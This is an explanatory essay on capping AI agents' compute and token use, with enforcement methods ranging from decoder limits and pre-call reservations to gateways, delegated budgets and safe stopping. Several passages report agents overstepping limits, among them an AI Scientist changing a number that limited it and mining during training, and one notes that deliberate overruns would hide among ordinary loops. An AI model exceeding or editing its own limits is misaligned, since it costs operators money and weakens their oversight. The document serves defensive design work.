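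The design also forces a model that refuses the harmful tool to fail at its job, so the experiment measures how the model trades success against a rule when it can't have both. Giving it a legitimate alternative might lower the rate, as it did in Gomez's experiment. The tools in *PropensityBench* were also simulated, and a model that recognized the scenario as a test might behave better or worse with real ones.

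Wang and colleagues compared tight and loose budgets directly. Tightening the budget changed which mistakes models made and, in most cases, reduced the number of problems they solved. But the test gave the models no rule to break and no way to obtain more actions, so it couldn't have detected a harmful shortcut. An experiment that combined the two designs, with a real token limit and a forbidden way to extend it, would be more informative than either.

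### What the record shows about motive

Most of these incidents can be explained by agents simply trying to finish their tasks. The accounting agent kept retrying, GPT 5.6 Sol started an expensive script, and the AI Scientist changed a number that limited it. An agent can do all of this without representing compute as valuable.

Some evidence counts against a general drive to use more resources. Unlike the maximizer in Arbital's pink-car argument, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left about 99% of its budget unused. The agents in Wang and colleagues' looser condition often gave up on problems they had enough budget to solve. Current models evidently don't weigh each extra token against a small gain in the probability of success, so predictions that depend on such precise maximization are unlikely to describe them well.

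Ordinary overruns would also hide deliberate ones. The cap stopped 35% of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs. If 1% of all runs had involved a deliberate attempt to exceed the budget, and the cap had stopped every one of them, they would make up only about 3% of the stopped runs. An operator who looked only at spending would have almost no chance of picking them out, and public bug reports would probably describe them as loops.

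Poor budgeting can also put an agent in the same position as the pass-or-fail agent that was one unit short. An agent that underestimates its needs will often run low when the job is nearly done, and it tends to recognize failure too late to prepare a useful partial result. It could then have a strong reason to seek 2,000 more tokens, even if it had no general goal of acquiring compute.

An investigator trying to show that an agent was seeking compute would need evidence that it knew about the limit, had an acceptable way to stop and exceeded the limit anyway. Repeating the task in a version where extra compute is useless would also help. If the agent still took more, habit or error would be the likelier cause, but if it no longer did, it was probably seeking the compute itself. None of the published cases includes this comparison. ROME's developers could attempt it because they have the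 training records and could rerun the episodes in which the mining began.

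## What must a cap cover in order to hold?

A cap has to hold whether an agent overspends because of a loop, a bad estimate or an attempt to get more compute. It also has to leave things in a tolerable state when it stops the agent.

### Enforcement outside the model

Telling a model how long to think influences the length of its reasoning but doesn't cap it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two Qwen models to solve school maths problems within 256, 512 or 1,024 reasoning tokens.

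| Tokens requested | Average used by Qwen3-8B | Average used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Quadrupling the requested token count raised the smaller model's token use by only 70%. Both models exceeded the tightest request and stayed well below the loosest, apparently because the problems needed a certain amount of reasoning regardless of the prompt. Even with the 1,024-token request, the smaller model exceeded the limit on 15.7% of the problems, and a cap has to hold on those too. Both models come from one family and the problems were easy for them, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

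*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a similar finding about TALE, a method that gives models a token budget in the prompt. TALE cut token use by 68% with little loss of accuracy, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. A prompted budget can therefore save a lot of compute on average without guaranteeing that any particular run stays within it.

A limit in the decoder, the part of the software that picks each new token, doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Verma recommends one for anyone who needs a firm bound. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B ran with thinking switched on and a decoder cap of 256 tokens for the whole response. Its reasoning averaged exactly 256 tokens, which left no room for answers, and it scored 8.4%. When the prompt requested 256 reasoning tokens instead, the same model used 433 and scored 92.0%. The two experiments weren't designed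 as a comparison, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from details of the setup.

A looser cap lowers accuracy much less. With thinking switched off, a 256-token cap cut off 59.2% of the model's responses, and accuracy was 51.6%. A 512-token cap cut off only 3.0%, and accuracy was 92.0%.

### Checking before each call

A limit on the whole run is harder to enforce exactly. Software that checks usage between calls, much as Docker's does between turns, detects an overrun only after it has happened. In one trial of Ye and Tan's system, which works this way, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it.

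The remedy is to reserve tokens before spending them. The software works out the most that the next call could use, which is the length of the prompt plus the maximum length of the response. It makes the call only if

$$\text{spent so far} + \text{most the next call can use} \le \text{budget}$$

and afterwards returns whatever the call didn't use. As long as no call exceeds its reservation, the total can't exceed the budget.

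Khan compared this method, which reserves budget before each call, with five common setups that either limited the number of steps or checked spending after each call. With an agent stuck in a retry loop, all five setups overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it matters in practice. Step limits could be especially poor substitutes for a spending cap, and in one test spending reached about 14 times the intended limit.

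Reserving money before each call can leave part of the budget unused, because the software has to set aside enough for the most expensive outcome. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call actually costs. Most of that money becomes available again after the call, so the waste appears mainly at the end of a run. In one test with a cap of 5 cents, the software completed 22 of 40 small tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the rest. An average task cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more, but at the measured rate of over-reservation the software had to set aside about 1.04 cents for the next one. Counting tokens exactly before each call nearly eliminates the waste, but it added roughly one to two seconds per call.

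### What the meter leaves out

A reservation works only if the software can calculate the most a call can use. Khan states that reasoning models break this assumption because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the client's output limit doesn't cover. Khan puts these at 5 to 50 times the visible output. But OpenAI describes its output limit as including reasoning tokens, so whether a limit covers them evidently depends on the provider and the setting. An operator can check by setting a low limit, giving the model a hard problem and comparing the number of tokens billed with the limit.

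The software also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported half the true cost, and two-thirds of the sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the software's records with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%. The faults were simulated, but Khan also found four bug reports about usage accounting in a single agent library. Cancelling a response midway can cause the same problem, because the final usage record may never reach the client.

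Tools need limits of their own, since a command that takes a few tokens to write can run for hours. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which all model and tool calls pass through a central gateway. The gateway keeps a ledger of tokens and separately limits how many tool calls the agent makes, how long each one runs and how much text it returns.

The limit on returned text matters because the agent has to read what its tools send back, so an attacker can use up its budget with long results. Chen and colleagues padded one tool result per task with repetitive text. As the padding grew from 64 to 512 kibibytes, an unprotected agent's average use rose from 285,500 to 912,800 tokens. With the full system, average use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens. At 512 kibibytes, its success rate was three percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

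A gateway can meter only what passes through it. When an agent starts a training job on 100 rented servers, the gateway records one short tool call, and only the company that runs the servers can measure the job. Khan notes that Amazon's cloud service can automatically cut off an account whose spending passes a threshold. The customer's software can't bypass such a limit, but the limit applies to a whole account with one provider, so it can't divide the money among agents or add up what they spend with different companies. An operator can use the provider's limit for the account's total and a gateway for each agent's share. The agent also must not hold passwords that let it reach a model or a cloud account directly, because it could then spend without the gateway recording anything.

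### Budgets for delegated work

Ye and Tan cite a 2025 case in which two of four cooperating agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. The system had no budget. If each agent had been given its own budget, the total would still have depended on the number of agents.

Their solution is a conservation rule. If an agent has a budget B and gives its helpers budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

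$$\sum_i b_i \le B$$

The agent's own use has to fit within B as well, so Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected use. An agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 12,000 and give four helpers 22,000 each. If a helper splits its 22,000 between its own use and helpers of its own, the total still can't exceed 100,000, however long the chain becomes. When a helper finishes early, its unused tokens can go back into a shared pool.

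In a test on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens per topic, the rule had no reported violations. This result concerns the budgets the agents received, which added up correctly. But the 56,000-token overrun happened in the same experiment, when one agent spent 40% more than its share. A conservation rule therefore bounds spending only if another mechanism, such as reserving tokens before every call, keeps each agent within its budget.

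In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. Limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance. One of the limits, a 50,000-token cap, can't have stopped any of these runs, because a single run that reached it would have raised the variance in token use to at least 31 million, and the reported variance is 10.1 million. The savings must have come from the other limits, which included a maximum of three revision rounds instead of six and information about the budget in the agents' prompts.

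Separate budgets also keep sub-agents from exceeding a shared limit when several check the balance before any of them has used any tokens. If four sub-agents each see 100,000 tokens available and use them all, they use 400,000 in total. Giving each one its own budget of 25,000 keeps the total within 100,000 regardless of timing.

Khan's program with this error overspent in all 30 runs. A lock that made the sub-agents take turns accessing the balance prevented the overspending every time. Khan also tested an equal split. Each of the three sub-agents needed 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

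| Arrangement | Total budget | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal split | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The safe arrangements let fewer sub-agents run than the budget could have supported. The lock admitted only one because the software reserved 31 units for each, although two together would have used no more than the 60 available. The equal split gave each sub-agent 20 units, which was too little for any of them to start.

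Agents that share a pool can use more of a budget than agents with fixed shares, but they may divide it unevenly. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents drew on a 5-cent pool. They spent 4 cents in total, and one made 11 calls while another made only two. The cap held, but an agent that acts quickly can leave too little for the others.

To keep programmers from forgetting the lock, Khan wrote the budget in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that copies a value or reuses it after passing it on. This protects a budget inside one running program. Agents on several machines need a central service that hands out tokens, which Khan only outlines.

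### A budget that doesn't refill

A prepaid account that charges a credit card for another $50 whenever its balance drops below $10 never stops anything by itself. The same can happen with tokens, because the total depends on how often the budget is renewed:

$$\text{total use} \le \text{size of each budget} \times \text{number of budgets}$$

If software restarts a failed run up to 19 times and gives it a fresh 100,000 tokens each time, the job can use two million tokens. A daily allowance of 100,000 tokens permits 36.5 million a year. Such an allowance is useful for limiting how fast a job uses tokens, but it doesn't limit the total if the job can continue the next day.

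Renewing an agent's budget after a failure is especially risky. A stuck agent gets more tokens to use without making progress, and an attacker who can cause errors can make the operator pay for as many attempts as the software allows.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by attaching budgets to subtasks instead of agents. The operator's software fixes the list of subtasks before the run begins, so the agent can't add to it, and each subtask receives an ordinary budget at most once. Restarting the agent, changing its plan or renaming it doesn't create another budget, because the ledger still shows that the subtask has had one.

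Interrupted subtasks can draw on a recovery pool, which the software sets aside at the start and never refills. If the run has 100,000 tokens and 20% goes into the pool, all recoveries share 20,000 tokens, whether there is one interruption or ten. The software also limits the number of recovery attempts across the run.

These restrictions had little effect on success rates or token use when nobody was attacking the agent. In customer-service and similar tasks, agents based on a Qwen model succeeded 76% of the time with or without the system. Agents based on a DeepSeek model succeeded 86% of the time with it and 83% without it. Average token use changed by less than 2% for both models.

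The method suits work whose steps are known in advance. It would be harder to apply to open-ended research, where an agent legitimately needs to add subtasks as it discovers them. The guarantee also covers only one run. Anyone who can resubmit the job, including an agent with permission to start runs, gets a new budget, so the operator still needs a limit on the total across runs.

### Stopping without leaving damage

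A cap that works will stop some tasks partway through. If an agent reaches its limit while moving customer records to a new database, the records will be split between the old database and the new one, and the company's website may not work properly with either. An agent paying a bill may send the payment but run out of tokens before reading the confirmation. Trying again might pay the bill twice, while giving up might leave it unpaid.

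Before resuming an interrupted subtask, Chen and colleagues' system checks what the subtask's last actions did. It may retry an action that never took effect, and it keeps the result of one that did. If it can't tell whether an action took effect, it doesn't repeat it. Under three kinds of simulated attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of their tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it. These are completion rates, so they don't show how much damage the unfinished tasks left behind.

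Even with recovery, a cap can turn an overspending attack into a failed task. In the heaviest version of one attack, the attacker added text that stayed in the conversation, so the agent had to process it again at every step. The protected agent used 22.5% fewer tokens than the unprotected one but completed 43% of its tasks instead of 57%.

Stopping the model also doesn't stop the processes it has started. A 24-hour training job will keep running even if the agent that launched it runs out of tokens after five minutes. The operator needs either a record of every such process or a rule that each one shuts down unless someone renews its permission to run. Khan's outline for sharing budgets across machines uses time-limited permissions of this kind, called leases. If the agent can renew leases itself, each renewal has to count against a total, or the job can run indefinitely.

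An agent can often avoid a messy stop if it keeps some tokens for finishing safely. Let F be the number of tokens it needs to undo or complete its current changes and write a report, and let q be the most that its next step could use. It should take another ordinary step only if

$$\text{tokens remaining} \ge F + q$$

With a budget of 100,000 tokens, F = 12,000 and q = 8,000, the agent stops ordinary work once fewer than 20,000 tokens remain, so it always has at least 12,000 for the safe finish. Ye and Tan give the similar example of a warning when an agent has used 80% of whichever resource is closest to its limit.

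The reserve rules out some tasks that would otherwise fit within the cap, such as one that needs 90,000 tokens of ordinary work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents under attack used only 19% to 39% of their recovery pools. Unused tokens consume no energy and usually cost no money, but the agents might have completed a few more tasks if they could have used those tokens for ordinary work.

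F is also hard to choose. It tends to grow as the agent makes more changes, and models estimate their own token use poorly. Arranging the work so that stopping takes no tokens can be simpler. In the dashboard example, the agent edits a separate copy of the code, so a run that ends early leaves the live version untouched. Many databases can likewise discard an unfinished group of changes. This doesn't work for emails and most payments, so the agent should send those only when it has enough budget left to confirm the result.

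### Harm that fits within the budget

If all these measures work, an operator can cap the compute an agent uses and what it commissions from others, but the agent can still do anything that fits within the cap. The energy needed to give a command doesn't limit the command's effects, so an agent might read 2,000 tokens of instructions, misunderstand them and delete a customer database with a 50-token command. The run would be short and cheap, with no retries or unusually long responses, so an operator who looked only at spending would probably rate it among the day's best.

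Preventing such harm requires permissions, which determine what an agent may do, and limits on the effects of each action, such as a maximum payment. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging each risky action against a separate reserve for possible losses. If the reserve is too small, the software replaces the action with a safer one, for instance by recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out or by asking a person to approve a large payment.
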